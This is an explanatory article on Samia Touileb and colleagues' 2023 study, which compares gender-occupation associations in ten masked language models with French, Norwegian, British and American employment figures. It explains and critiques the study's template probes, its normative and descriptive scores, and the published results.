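# Samia Touileb on normative and descriptive gender bias in language models, measured against census data

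## Why compare a language model with employment figures?

Language models learn statistical patterns from large collections of text, and some of those patterns link gender with work. A model may give "she" a higher probability than "he" in a sentence about nursing, and do the reverse in a sentence about bricklaying. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have studied such associations since at least 2016, usually calling them gender bias. Calling an association biased requires a standard to compare it with. The standard could be an ideal in which every occupation goes equally with women and men, or it could be the workforce as national statistics agencies count it. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored ten language models against both, using employment figures from France, Norway, the United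 Kingdom and the United States.

Samia Touileb, the first author, is an associate professor of natural language processing at the University of Bergen in Norway. Her main interests are alignment, bias and fairness, according to her staff page, *Samia Touileb*, and she works mostly on languages with fewer digital resources than English, especially Norwegian. In *TryggLLM*, Touileb, Pedersen and Haugen (2026) published the first safety test set for Norwegian and found that between 18% and 48% of the responses from the open Norwegian models they tested were unsafe.

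### Reading an association out of a model

The 2023 paper is about masked language models, the best known of which is BERT, from 2018. During training, the software hides random words in ordinary sentences and adjusts the model until it predicts them well. For each hidden word, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and researchers can read those probabilities directly.

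In a template probe, the researcher writes a fixed sentence pattern, such as "[hidden word] works as a nurse", and looks up the probabilities the model gives to "she" and "he" in the empty slot. If "she" gets 0.3 and "he" gets 0.1, for example, "she" has three quarters of their combined probability, so the researcher records nursing as 75% female for that model. Repeating the probe with other occupations gives a profile of the whole labour market.

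That profile has the same form as an employment table, so the two are easy to compare. But an employment table counts workers, while a model's probabilities depend on how people write about workers. People may well write more about male nurses than female ones because male nurses are unusual.

### Two definitions of bias

Much of the literature on bias in NLP has been vague about what is wrong with the behaviour it measures. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on the subject and found that 32% had no apparent normative concern; many of these focused on system performance instead. Others named a harm and then measured something else. Thirty papers were motivated by allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce such harms. Most papers dealt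 in practice with representational harms, where a system stereotypes, demeans or fails to recognise a group.

Researchers have usually assumed that a language model should not link occupations with gender. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2022) questioned this assumption in *Occupational Biases in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models*, the direct forerunner of the 2023 paper. They agreed that models should not link gender with most stereotypes, but occupations do differ in their shares of women and men. Most Norwegian nurses, for example, are women. They argued that a model that reflects this fact might not be a problem in itself, but that a system that used it to reject male applicants for nursing jobs would do serious harm.

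They worked with two definitions of bias. One, from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*, covers automated systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain groups of people. The rejected male nurse is a clear case. But a template probe involves no applicant or decision, so it cannot by itself establish this kind of bias. At most, it can reveal a skew that may become unfair if people who build on the model don't account for it.

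The other definition, from Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, lends itself better to measurement. It treats bias as a gap between the outcomes a model predicts and the outcomes it ideally would predict. In their notation, an outcome disparity exists when

Q(Ŷ | A) ≁ P(Y | A)

where A is a human attribute such as gender, Q is the distribution of the model's predictions Ŷ, P is the ideal distribution of the outcome Y, and the struck-through sign means "is not similar to". For a probe about midwives, Q would be the model's split between "she" and "he", and P the split it ought to have.

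Whether a model counts as biased then depends on P, which Shah and colleagues leave to the researcher to choose. They consider the choice hard, partly because the actual distribution in the population may be unavailable. Where it is available, most people may not regard it as ideal, as with the share of women in computer science. People may also disagree morally about the ideal, in which case the framework allows a direction instead of a target, such as a move towards equal use of pronouns for computer scientists. The right choice also varies with the application, so the same model may count as biased in one use and unbiased in another.

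The choice of P matters a great deal for midwives, 99.8% of whom are women in the Norwegian figures. A model that gives "she" 99% of the probability is almost free of bias if P is the Norwegian workforce, and about as biased as a model can be if P is an even split. The reverse is true of a model that gives "she" 50%. The harms that Blodgett and colleagues list provide reasons for both choices. They include stereotyping, but also language that misrepresents how social groups are distributed in the population, which a model that described half of all midwives as men would arguably produce.

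Official figures are also useful to people who don't consider the present workforce ideal, because they are needed to distinguish a model that copies a skew from one that exaggerates it. Shah and colleagues cite a set of image captions in which 58% of those involving a person in a kitchen mentioned women; standard models trained on the set predicted women 63% of the time. Compared only with an even split, both numbers would be too high, and the comparison would not show where the extra five points came from.

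### GPT-2 and the US labour market

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) had already compared a language model with labour statistics in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*. They studied the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues a text instead of filling a gap in it. They collected 396,000 completions of sentences such as "The woman works as a ...", varying gender along with ethnicity, religion and other attributes. They matched 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs to US figures for 2019. Because they had prompted the model equally often for each group, they rescaled its output to the real make-up of the workforce before comparing the two.

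GPT-2 mostly followed the real gender shares of jobs, but where it departed from them it tended towards parity, so by this measure it showed less segregation than the US labour market. It overestimated women's share by an average of 8.7 percentage points in jobs where women hold less than a quarter of posts, and underestimated it by 6.5 points where they hold more than three quarters.

The model did worse on the range of jobs it gave to women. Eight jobs made up half of the completions for women, compared with sixteen for men. The five most common jobs for women took 41% of the completions, whereas the five largest occupations employ 17% of working women in the United States. The Norwegian work compares gender shares within each job, a method that would miss this kind of distortion. Kirk and colleagues thought models clearly should not worsen occupational segregation, but were less sure whether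 models should reflect it or correct for it.

### The Norwegian study of 2022

Touileb and colleagues made the comparison for Norwegian, using masked models and a much longer list of jobs. They compared the models with the Norwegian statistics bureau's percentages of women and men in 418 occupations. The list is fine-grained, with separate entries for "doctor" and "general practitioner". Some occupations are almost entirely one gender, such as chief engineer (99.6% men), while others are close to even, such as doctor (51.6% women) and lawyer (48.1% women).

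They tested four Norwegian models (NorBERT, NorBERT2, NB-BERT and NB-BERT_Large) and two multilingual ones (mBERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, and XLM-RoBERTa, trained on web pages in 100). They gave each model five probe tasks. The first two hid the pronoun in "she/he is a [occupation]" and "she/he works as a [occupation]". The third and fourth used the same sentences with a first name in place of the pronoun, and hid the occupation instead. The fifth also hid the occupation, in phrases like "the lawyer Oda". The 90 female and 71 male names came from lists of the most frequent Norwegian names between 1880 and 2021.

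For every occupation, the researchers turned the model's probabilities into percentages, as in the nursing example above, and subtracted the male percentage from the female one. They labelled the occupation female if the result was positive and male if it was negative. They did the same with the official figures and checked how well the two sets of labels agreed.

Their measure of agreement was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from precision and recall for each gender. For women, precision is the proportion of occupations marked female by the model that really have a female majority, and recall is the proportion of female-majority occupations that the model marks as female. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the average of the female F1 and the male F1, so the two genders carry equal weight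 however many occupations each dominates. A model that marked every occupation as male would have a female F1 of 0, so its macro F1 could not exceed 0.5.

| Probe (macro F1) | NorBERT | NorBERT2 | NB-BERT | NB-BERT_Large | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun, "is a" | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Pronoun, "works as a" | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
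| Name, "is a" | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Name, "works as a" | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| "The [occupation] [name]", balanced | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| "The [occupation] [name]", clearly skewed | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

NB-BERT and NB-BERT_Large had the highest F1 on the first task, 0.75, and mBERT had the lowest, 0.52. The mBERT figure is the average of 0.74 for male occupations and 0.30 for female ones, so the model came close to labelling every occupation male. All six models had a lower F1 for female occupations than for male ones. Touileb and colleagues suspected that the amount of Norwegian training text mattered, since NorBERT, the weakest Norwegian model on this task, was trained on about two billion words and NB-BERT on about 18.5 billion. That is plausible, but the models were also trained on different kinds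 of text, and the study did not vary one factor at a time.

Small changes in wording changed the scores considerably. When "is a" was replaced with "works as a", which means almost the same thing, NorBERT2 fell from 0.73 to 0.54 while NB-BERT_Large rose from 0.75 to 0.82. NorBERT scored only 0.35 on one of the name tasks but led all the models on clearly skewed occupations in the phrase "the [occupation] [name]". The researchers guessed that this was because newspapers, a large part of NorBERT's training text, often introduce people this way. They conceded that template probes are fragile. A ranking of models based on a single sentence pattern is therefore not very reliable.

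The study also looked separately at clearly skewed occupations, where one gender held at least 75% of the jobs, and balanced ones, where each gender held between 45% and 55%. There were 31 clearly female, 106 clearly male and 49 balanced occupations. The larger Norwegian models matched the clearly skewed occupations well. On the first task, NorBERT2, NB-BERT and NB-BERT_Large reached F1 values of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.89 for the clearly female ones. However, these results cover only part of the labour market, since 232 of the 418 occupations were neither clearly skewed nor balanced.

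Touileb and colleagues concluded that none of the models represented gender-balanced occupations correctly and that the models mostly treated them as male. On the second task, mBERT did not mark any balanced occupation as female. With "works as a", however, several models marked balanced occupations mainly as female. Across the tasks, models tend to assign a balanced occupation to one gender or the other, and which gender depends on the model and the sentence.

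The F1 measure is poorly suited to these cases because it depends only on which side of 50% a model falls. Doctors in Norway are 51.6% women, so the study's reference labels the occupation female, and a model that put the share of women at 95% would be scored as right while one that put it at 49% would be scored as wrong. The researchers partly made up for this by plotting the actual percentages for a few hand-picked occupations, including doctor, judge and diplomat, and no model came near the real distribution for these. But a few examples are not enough to rank the models, and the study had no score for balance across the full list. It also had no figures from other countries, so it could not show whether the pattern was peculiar to Norway. The researchers planned to add other countries next, each with models for its own language.

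## How are the two scores calculated?

In May 2023, Touileb and colleagues carried out this plan in a seven-page paper for EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. They replaced the F1 measure with two percentages, one for agreement with the official figures and one for agreement with an even split. The paper describes some steps only briefly, so readers have to work them out from its tables.

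### The employment figures

The researchers downloaded lists of occupations in October 2022, with the shares of women and men in each.

| Country | Source | Occupations | Probe sentences | Models scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Dares, the labour ministry's statistics department | 235 | 12,726 | CamemBERT, BARThez |
| Norway | utdanning.no, a public careers website | 415 | 69,720 | NorBERT, NorBERT2, NB-BERT, NB-BERT_Large |
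| United Kingdom | Nomis, the Office for National Statistics' labour market service | 325 | 50,700 | BERT and RoBERTa, base and large |
| United States | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 314 | 48,984 | BERT and RoBERTa, base and large |

The paper calls all of this census data, but at least two of the four sources are sample surveys, whereas a census tries to count everyone. The US figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, and the UK figures come from the Annual Population Survey, which also samples households. The Norwegian website takes its figures from the national statistics bureau. The paper doesn't explain how the French and Norwegian bodies collected their data.

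The difference matters most for small occupations, where a survey may reach only a few people. This might explain why the UK figures put dancers and choreographers in the same group as midwives, at more than 98% women.

All the lists gave occupations in the masculine, some in the singular and some in the plural. A native speaker of Norwegian and French and a proficient speaker of English added the missing forms by hand, so that each occupation had masculine and feminine forms in both singular and plural.

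### Building the probes

Each probe consists of an identifier, a predicate and an occupation, as in "The sisters worked as nurses". The 28 identifiers for each language include pronouns, general words such as "the woman" and "the men", family words such as "the uncle" and "the daughters", and words for children such as "the boy".

Each language also has six predicates, most with separate singular and plural forms. In English they are "works as", "worked as", "will work as", "is going to work as", "wants to work as" and "wanted to work as". The Norwegian predicates are close equivalents, while the French ones mostly use the verb "to be", as in "is", "was" and "wanted to be". Touileb and colleagues included past, present and future because earlier work by Touileb had found that probes like these are sensitive to tense.

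For Norway, multiplying 415 occupations by 28 identifiers and 6 predicates gives exactly the 69,720 probes in the table. The British and American totals match 26 identifiers instead of 28, so the researchers may have left two out. The French total is only about a third of the 39,480 probes the same multiplication gives, and the researchers do not explain the gap.

The software then hides the identifier, and the researchers record the probability the model gives to it in the empty slot.

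The ten models were trained on different kinds of text. BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, and RoBERTa on the same text plus news and web pages. NorBERT2 was trained on about 15 billion words, partly from the web and partly from a large Norwegian collection that includes newspapers and government reports. CamemBERT was trained on a filtered web crawl, and BARThez on text from the web, Wikipedia and several smaller collections. BARThez is a different type of model, trained to rebuild damaged passages, but it can also give probabilities for a hidden word. The ten models do not include the multilingual ones from the 2022 study.

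### From probabilities to a percentage

Two equations reduce the many probabilities for each occupation to one number per gender. The paper prints them as

proba_G = (Σ_i T_p) / |i|  (1)

score_O = (Σ_proba_G T_O) / |T_O|  (2)

In equation (1), G is a gender, i runs over the identifiers of that gender, and |i| is the number of identifiers. T_p is a template with predicate p, but the equation sums the probability the model gives to each identifier in that template. The result, proba_G, is the average probability of a female (or male) identifier in front of one predicate. In equation (2), O is an occupation, T_O is the set of templates about that occupation, and |T_O| is the number of templates. The equation averages proba_G over these templates, and the researchers calculate it separately for women and men.

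This example uses invented numbers, two identifiers per gender and two predicates. In "[hidden word] works as a nurse", a model gives "she" 0.30 and "the woman" 0.10, which average 0.20. With "worked as", the same words get 0.18 and 0.06, which average 0.12. The female score for nurses is the mean of 0.20 and 0.12, or 0.16. If the same steps give a male score of 0.04, the model's share of women among nurses is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 80%.

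The paper's equations don't include this last division. The text mentions normalising the probabilities but gives no formula. Touileb and colleagues presumably calculated the percentages as they had in 2022.

Because the equations average raw probabilities, common words have much more influence than rare ones. A model may easily give "she" a thousand times the probability of "the aunts", so adding "the aunts" to the list would hardly change the result. The 28 identifiers therefore add less variety than you would expect from their number, at least in the singular.

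The English and Norwegian lists also have 15 female identifiers but only 13 male ones, because they include "lady" and "ladies" but no male counterpart. The French list has 14 of each. Suppose a model gives "she" and "he" 0.30 each and every other identifier almost nothing. Dividing by 15 for women and 13 for men produces averages of 0.020 and 0.023, so the share of women comes out at 46.4% even though the model treats the two pronouns identically. That 3.6-point error uses up most of the five points of leeway that the scores allow around an even split. If the researchers did use 26 identifiers for English and dropped the two "lady" words, the English scores don't have this problem.

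### Sorting occupations into categories

Both scores use official figures to classify each occupation as female, male or balanced. As in the 2022 study, an occupation is balanced if each gender holds 45–55% of the jobs, but any occupation in which one gender holds more than 55% now counts as skewed towards that gender.

The descriptive score is the percentage of occupations for which the model's results agree with the official figures. The normative score is the percentage for which the model gives both genders a share within the 45–55% band, regardless of the official figures. The paper is somewhat unclear on this point, because one sentence applies the normative band to the census data. The definition is clearer in *NorBench* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023), a set of standard tests for Norwegian language models whose authors include all three researchers. *NorBench* describes the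 normative ideal as equal representation in each occupation, within the same band.

The paper calls both numbers "bias scores", but a higher score means closer agreement with the standard in question. A model with a normative score of 90% would therefore be much less biased, by the normative standard, than one with a score of 10%.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers decided whether a model's output matched the official figures. They probably sorted the model's percentages into the same three categories and counted the matches, which would fit the published tables. For example, NorBERT's descriptive scores for balanced, female and male occupations are 1.46, 22.34 and 15.50, which add up to its overall score of 39.31 except for rounding. Each score must therefore be a share of all occupations rather than a success rate within its own category.

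The researchers also appear to have scored the singular and plural forms of each occupation separately, because one Norwegian score in the tables is 0.12%, half of the 0.24% that a single occupation out of 415 would contribute. If so, the choice of identifiers matters more, because English and Norwegian have no gendered plural pronoun and their plural probes depend entirely on nouns such as "the women" and "the brothers".

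### A worked example

All the percentages in this table are invented. "Pass" means that the occupation counts towards the score.

| Women in the official figures | Women according to the model | Descriptive test | Normative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | Pass | Fail |
| 80% | 50% | Fail | Pass |
| 80% | 20% | Fail | Fail |
| 50% | 78% | Fail | Fail |
| 50% | 50% | Pass | Pass |
| 50% | 20% | Fail | Fail |
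| 60% | 99% | Pass | Fail |
| 60% | 54% | Fail | Pass |

A model can pass both tests only for an occupation that is balanced in the official figures. To pass the normative test, its share must fall within the band, which puts the occupation in the model's balanced category, and this matches the official figures only if they are balanced too. For an occupation that is 80% female, a model can pass at most one test.

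This limits how high the two scores can be together. About 12% of the occupations in the 2022 study were balanced. If that proportion holds for the 2023 list, a model that matched the Norwegian workforce perfectly would have a descriptive score of 100% and a normative score of 12%. A model that gave every occupation an even split would have a descriptive score of 12% and a normative score of 100%. In that case, the two scores could add up to at most 112%, so when a model's descriptive score is high, a low normative score is partly a consequence of the labour market.

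The 60% rows show a more serious weakness. In an occupation where 60% of workers are women, a model that estimates 99% passes the descriptive test despite being 39 points off, while one that estimates 54% fails despite being only six points off. The descriptive score therefore cannot distinguish a model that reproduces a skew from one that greatly exaggerates it, although making that distinction is one of the main reasons for using official figures. The 2022 study warned that later uses of a model could exaggerate stereotypes about occupations, but neither its F1 measure nor the 2023 score can detect exaggeration in the model itself. The average gap in percentage points would reveal it, and the researchers already had the numbers to calculate it. Kirk and colleagues had reported such gaps for GPT-2 two years earlier.

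A model can also get a high descriptive score by always giving the same answer. If 60% of a country's occupations are male by the 55% rule, a model that labels every occupation male scores 60% without distinguishing between any two jobs. Macro F1 had penalised such a model. The problem is visible in the separate scores for female, male and balanced occupations, but not in the overall score.

Samuel and colleagues raised a related concern that the metric might favour models skewed towards one gender. In their tests, mBERT had the highest normative score even though it links occupations strongly with men. By the definitions above, such a skew could inflate the descriptive score but hardly the normative one, where a clear lean towards men in any occupation counts as a failure. A model that leans towards men in most occupations can still have the highest normative score if it is balanced in more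 occupations than the other models are.

### Limits of the design

Touileb and colleagues say the major limitation of their work is that it covers only two genders. The official figures have only two categories, so they could not be compared with a third. In the Norwegian study, the researchers had left out the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" for this reason and because Norwegians rarely use it.

The researchers also note that their probes all link a person to a job in much the same way, and that more varied sentences might give a better picture. Another limit is that English and French are spoken in many countries, so a model of either language has no single workforce to reflect. They compare the same English models with both British and American figures. If an occupation is balanced in one country and skewed in the other, a model that gives it the same gender split in both comparisons has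 to fail one of the two descriptive tests.

The design has other problems that the paper does not discuss. The official figures describe who holds a job now, but only one of the six predicates in each language refers to current employment. "Worked as" refers to an earlier workforce, and "wants to work as" refers to people's ambitions. A model could correctly associate women more strongly with wanting to be a pilot than with being one, but the researchers would average the two associations before comparing the result with current employment.

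The method has a greater problem in French, where many job titles differ by gender. A female nurse is an "infirmière" and a male nurse an "infirmier". The researchers matched the occupation to the hidden identifier, so the sentence for "elle" (she) contains the feminine noun and the sentence for "il" (he) the masculine one. Because the visible noun indicates the gender of the hidden word, a high probability for "elle" before "est infirmière" shows mainly that the model has learned French grammar. Comparing it with the probability of "il" before "est infirmier" is weak evidence of which gender the model links with nursing. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the whole sentences would be more informative.

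Some French titles, such as "dentiste", are the same for both genders, so the difficulty affects only some occupations. The masculine plural is also a problem because the researchers count "ils" as male, although "ils sont infirmiers" can describe either a group of men or a mixed group.

The list of French predicates also contains verb forms that don't fit the identifiers. All the identifiers are in the third person, but "serons" goes with "we", and "veux" and "voulais" go with "I" or "you". These may be misprints in the appendix. If the probes contained them, the grammar would lead the model to favour "je" or "nous" (I or we), and the probabilities for "elle" (she) or "le père" (the father) would be a poor measure of gender bias.

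Some statistical categories are not phrases that people use. The British list includes "roofer, roof tiler and slater" and "barrister and judge", and the number of British probes suggests that each category went into the sentences as a single title. Few writers would say that someone works as a barrister and judge, so a model has seen little text like this. Its answer may depend more on the individual words than on what it has learned about the occupation.

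## What did the ten models score, and what do the numbers show?

Touileb and colleagues compared each Norwegian and French model with census data from one country and each English model with data from two, making fourteen pairings. All figures below are percentages of occupations. The first five columns come from the paper, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model (country) | Normative | Descriptive | Balanced part | Female part | Male part | Fails both tests |
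|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT (Norway) | 16.23 | 39.31 | 1.46 | 22.34 | 15.50 | 45.92 |
| NorBERT2 (Norway) | 3.17 | 34.67 | 0.24 | 33.57 | 0.85 | 62.40 |
| NB-BERT (Norway) | 18.55 | 36.50 | 1.46 | 23.68 | 11.35 | 46.41 |
| NB-BERT_Large (Norway) | 11.35 | 40.90 | 0.12 | 33.82 | 6.95 | 47.87 |
| BERT-base (UK) | 18.05 | 35.33 | 1.54 | 33.02 | 0.77 | 48.16 |
| BERT-large (UK) | 13.73 | 40.43 | 1.23 | 31.63 | 7.56 | 47.07 |
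| RoBERTa-base (UK) | 0.15 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 65.29 |
| RoBERTa-large (UK) | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 34.56 | 0.00 | 65.44 |
| BERT-base (US) | 17.25 | 43.29 | 2.39 | 39.93 | 0.95 | 41.85 |
| BERT-large (US) | 12.46 | 48.88 | 1.75 | 40.09 | 7.02 | 40.41 |
| RoBERTa-base (US) | 0.15 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 57.04 |
| RoBERTa-large (US) | 0.31 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 42.81 | 0.00 | 56.88 |
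| CamemBERT (France) | 10.46 | 34.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 34.10 | 55.44 |
| BARThez (France) | 6.45 | 37.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 37.08 | 56.47 |

The normative scores run from 0.00 to 18.55 and the descriptive scores from 34.10 to 48.88. The researchers called the normative results fairly weak but unsurprising, and most of the descriptive ones "adequate". In their view, most models reflect the real distribution of occupations to a certain extent. Every model did worst on balanced occupations, which they took as a hint that models tie most occupations to one gender. They advised readers to compare models only within a country, because the lists of occupations differ between countries.

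Larger versions of a model tend to be closer to the workforce's gender balance and further from an even split. BERT-large scores more than five points higher than BERT-base on the descriptive measure in both countries and more than four points lower on the normative one. NB-BERT and NB-BERT_Large differ in the same way, but the two sizes of RoBERTa have almost identical scores.

### Is a descriptive score of 35% or 40% adequate?

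The paper gives no baseline for the descriptive score, but two are easy to work out. One is to pick "female", "male" or "balanced" at random for each occupation, which would be right 33.3% of the time on average. On a list of 325 occupations, chance would usually move that score by up to about five points. Half of the fourteen descriptive scores are within four points of 33.3%.

The other baseline is a program that gives the same answer every time. RoBERTa-large comes very close to this, since its scores on the British figures are exactly those of a model that called every occupation female. Its normative score is zero, so it never gave an occupation a balanced split. Its score for male-dominated occupations is also zero, so it never gave one of them a clear male majority. It must therefore have labelled all of them female, including bricklayers and roofers, more than 98% of whom are men.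 Its whole descriptive score of 34.56 comes from female-dominated occupations.

RoBERTa-base has the same descriptive score, and its normative score of 0.15 corresponds to one singular or plural form out of about 650. Both models also score zero for male-dominated occupations in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women made up 5.1% of firefighters and 2.2% of tree trimmers in 2021.

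The two French models have the opposite problem. Neither matched any female-dominated occupations, although the French list includes midwives and secretaries. Models trained on billions of words of French have surely learned that most midwives are women, so the probes are the more likely cause. "Il est" ("he is" or "it is") is a very common way to begin a French sentence, and because the method averages raw probabilities, "il" could outweigh all the other identifiers.

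Always answering "female" is also a poor strategy in these countries. If 34.56% of British occupations are female-dominated, the other 65.44% are male-dominated or balanced. A program that always answered "male" would score higher than all four British results, the best of which is 40.43, unless more than a quarter of the occupations are balanced. In Norway, about 12% of occupations were balanced in the 2022 study.

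That study also allows a rough estimate for Norway. With the probe "works as", mBERT labelled nearly every occupation male and had an F1 of 0.76 for male occupations. For a model that labels every occupation male, F1 equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the proportion of occupations with a male majority. An F1 of 0.76 gives a p of about 0.61. Even if every balanced occupation had a slight male majority, nearly half of the list would still be more than 55% male. Labelling every occupation male would therefore score close to 50%. By this standard, "adequate" is too generous, since NB-BERT_Large, the best Norwegian model, scored 40.90.

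A constant answer also explains most of the difference in scores between the two English-speaking countries. The researchers noted that BERT did best on the US figures. RoBERTa gave practically the same answer in both countries, yet scored 8.25 points higher on the American list than on the British one because more of the American occupations are female-dominated. BERT's gains were similar, at 7.96 points for BERT-base and 8.45 for BERT-large, so they don't suggest that it reflects American work any better than British work.

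BERT-large did learn something about occupations, though. It beats the always-female baseline by about six points in each country and recognises some male-dominated occupations. BERT-base beats that baseline by less than one point.

### Do the models do worst on balanced occupations?

The researchers' comparison between the groups is misleading because each part of the descriptive score is a share of all occupations. Few occupations are balanced, so even a perfect model would score low for that group, about 12% in Norway. The comparison also doesn't hold for BERT-base, which scored higher on balanced occupations than on male-dominated ones in both countries.

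Their conclusion is better supported once the share of gender-balanced occupations is taken into account. If 12% of Norwegian occupations are balanced, NorBERT and NB-BERT recognised about one in eight of them, while random guessing would have found one in three.

The models sometimes produce even splits, but usually for the wrong occupations. NorBERT gave a balanced split to 16.23% of occupations, but only 1.46% of occupations were balanced both in its output and in the official figures. About 9% of its even splits were therefore correct, slightly fewer than random assignment would produce. The share is about 1% for NB-BERT_Large and zero for the French models. A higher normative score therefore doesn't show that a model has learned which occupations women and men share equally.

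Some of the errors depend on the 55% threshold for counting an occupation as female-dominated. In the US figures, tax examiners are 54.8% women and count as balanced, while wholesale and retail buyers are 55.1% women and count as female-dominated. Sampling error in a household survey could easily reverse these classifications. But this affects only occupations near the threshold, and most of the errors are much larger.

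### Occupations that fail both tests

A low normative score and a higher descriptive score invite a simple explanation, which is that the models fall short of the ideal because they mirror reality. The paper's figures make it possible to check this. The balanced part of the descriptive score counts exactly the occupations that pass both tests, so the share that fails both is

100 − descriptive − normative + balanced part

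This is 45.92% for NorBERT (100 − 39.31 − 16.23 + 1.46) and 65.44% for RoBERTa-large on the British figures. The formula relies on the three-way sorting that the paper's tables imply.

In each of these cases, the model leans clearly towards one gender while the workforce is balanced or leans the other way. Such occupations outnumber those that match the official figures in twelve of the fourteen pairings. The exceptions are BERT-base and BERT-large on the US data, where about 40% of occupations still fail both tests.

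So most of these models reflect both the actual workforce and the balanced ideal poorly. A female majority among bricklayers, for example, would fail both standards. The models' scores are also far below the limit set by the conflict between the two standards. In Norway, the highest possible total is about 112%, but NorBERT, the highest of the four Norwegian models, reaches 55.54%. It could improve a great deal by one standard without getting worse by the other.

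### The same models under different probes

Some of these errors may come partly from the probes rather than the models, because NorBERT2 had very different results a year earlier on nearly the same list of occupations. When Touileb and colleagues tested it in 2022 with "she" and "he" and the words "works as", it had an F1 of 0.87 on the 106 clearly male occupations. To reach that value, it must have labelled at least 77% of them male, or about 19% of the whole list. In 2023 its score for male-dominated occupations was 0.85%.

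The new 55% threshold cannot explain the drop. It could only have moved occupations from the male category to the balanced one, and NorBERT2 put just 3.17% of occupations in the balanced category. Most of the change must come from the wording of the probes, which now included nouns such as "the uncle", plural forms and five more predicates. The ranking of the Norwegian models also changed. NorBERT was the weakest of the four on the first task in 2022 but had the second-highest descriptive score in 2023, while NorBERT2 dropped to last place.

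Touileb (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes*, had already measured how much small changes in wording matter. She took 353 Norwegian occupations in which the shares of women and men differed by more than 15 percentage points, translated them into English, and tested the same four Norwegian and four English models. For each sentence, she recorded only whether "she" or "he" was more probable. In the present tense, five of the eight models linked most occupations with men, the exceptions being NorBERT2, NB-BERT and RoBERTa-large. In the 2023 results, all the English and Norwegian models matched more female-dominated occupations than male-dominated ones, and RoBERTa-base went from leaning male to labelling almost every occupation female.

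Touileb then changed the tense or added "not", and counted the occupations that moved from one gender to the other.

| Model | Moved by "worked as" | Of these, towards male | Moved by "does not work as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorBERT | 20.39% | 100% | 20.39% |
| NorBERT2 | 33.71% | 97.47% | 57.50% |
| NB-BERT | 9.91% | 97.14% | 25.49% |
| NB-BERT_Large | 5.66% | 15% | 9.63% |
| BERT-base | 8.35% | 100% | 6.62% |
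| BERT-large | 17.00% | 100% | 14.12% |
| RoBERTa-base | 9.51% | 93.93% | 17.29% |
| RoBERTa-large | 7.20% | 92% | 15.27% |

The past tense moved occupations towards men in every model except NB-BERT_Large. In NorBERT, 72 of the 353 occupations moved towards men and none moved towards women. The future tense moved occupations towards women in three of the Norwegian models. In NorBERT, "will work as" moved 16.99% of occupations, nearly all towards women. In most of the English models, the future tense also moved occupations towards men.

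Some of this may reflect how people write about work. Touileb suggested that writers may discuss future jobs more often for women, who were once shut out of many occupations, than for men. To explain the difference between the languages, she thought some of the Norwegian job titles might be rare in English-speaking countries and so only weakly linked with either gender in the English models. She presented this as a hypothesis that needed further work.

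Touileb concluded that negation had little effect, in line with earlier research showing that language models handle it poorly. She writes that fewer than 16% of occupations moved in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and probe, but her tables show 21. These include 14 of the 16 English combinations but only 7 of the 16 Norwegian ones, so her conclusion fits the English models much better. In NorBERT2, adding "not" to the present-tense sentence moved 57.50% of occupations, all towards men.

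A small shift is also a concern. "She works as a carpenter" and "She does not work as a carpenter" mean opposite things, so a model that gives both the same gender association is probably responding to the words "work" and "carpenter" rather than the whole statement. A template probe may then measure only which words tend to appear together in the training text, not a belief about who does the job.

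Touileb dealt with the problem of tense by combining the results from several tenses, and the 2023 paper did this with its six predicates. Averaging improves the method by making the result less dependent on any one sentence. But the average still depends on which sentences the researchers chose, and it cannot remove a skew that all of them share. The paper also gives no separate scores for each tense or identifier and no margins of error, so readers cannot tell how much the fourteen results would change with a different selection. The researchers published their templates and code, and a rerun with pronouns alone would show how much of the female skew comes from the nouns.

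### Other evidence on template probes

More recent work has found distortions even when researchers use many templates. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge a sentence's tone differently depending on which racial group it mentions. They used three sets of templates and a range of models, including both sizes of RoBERTa. Many of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when they were about White people than, on average, when they were about other groups.

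Kohankhaki and colleagues believe the models only appear to be biased against White people. They suspect the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from what readers would assume. American writers seldom describe someone as "a White cartoonist", so a template with that phrase is unlike the text the models learned from. Sentences about men, the usual default for gender, showed a similar pattern, but it was statistically significant less often. The explanation remains a conjecture because testing it properly would require training a large model from scratch on text that mentions race consistently.

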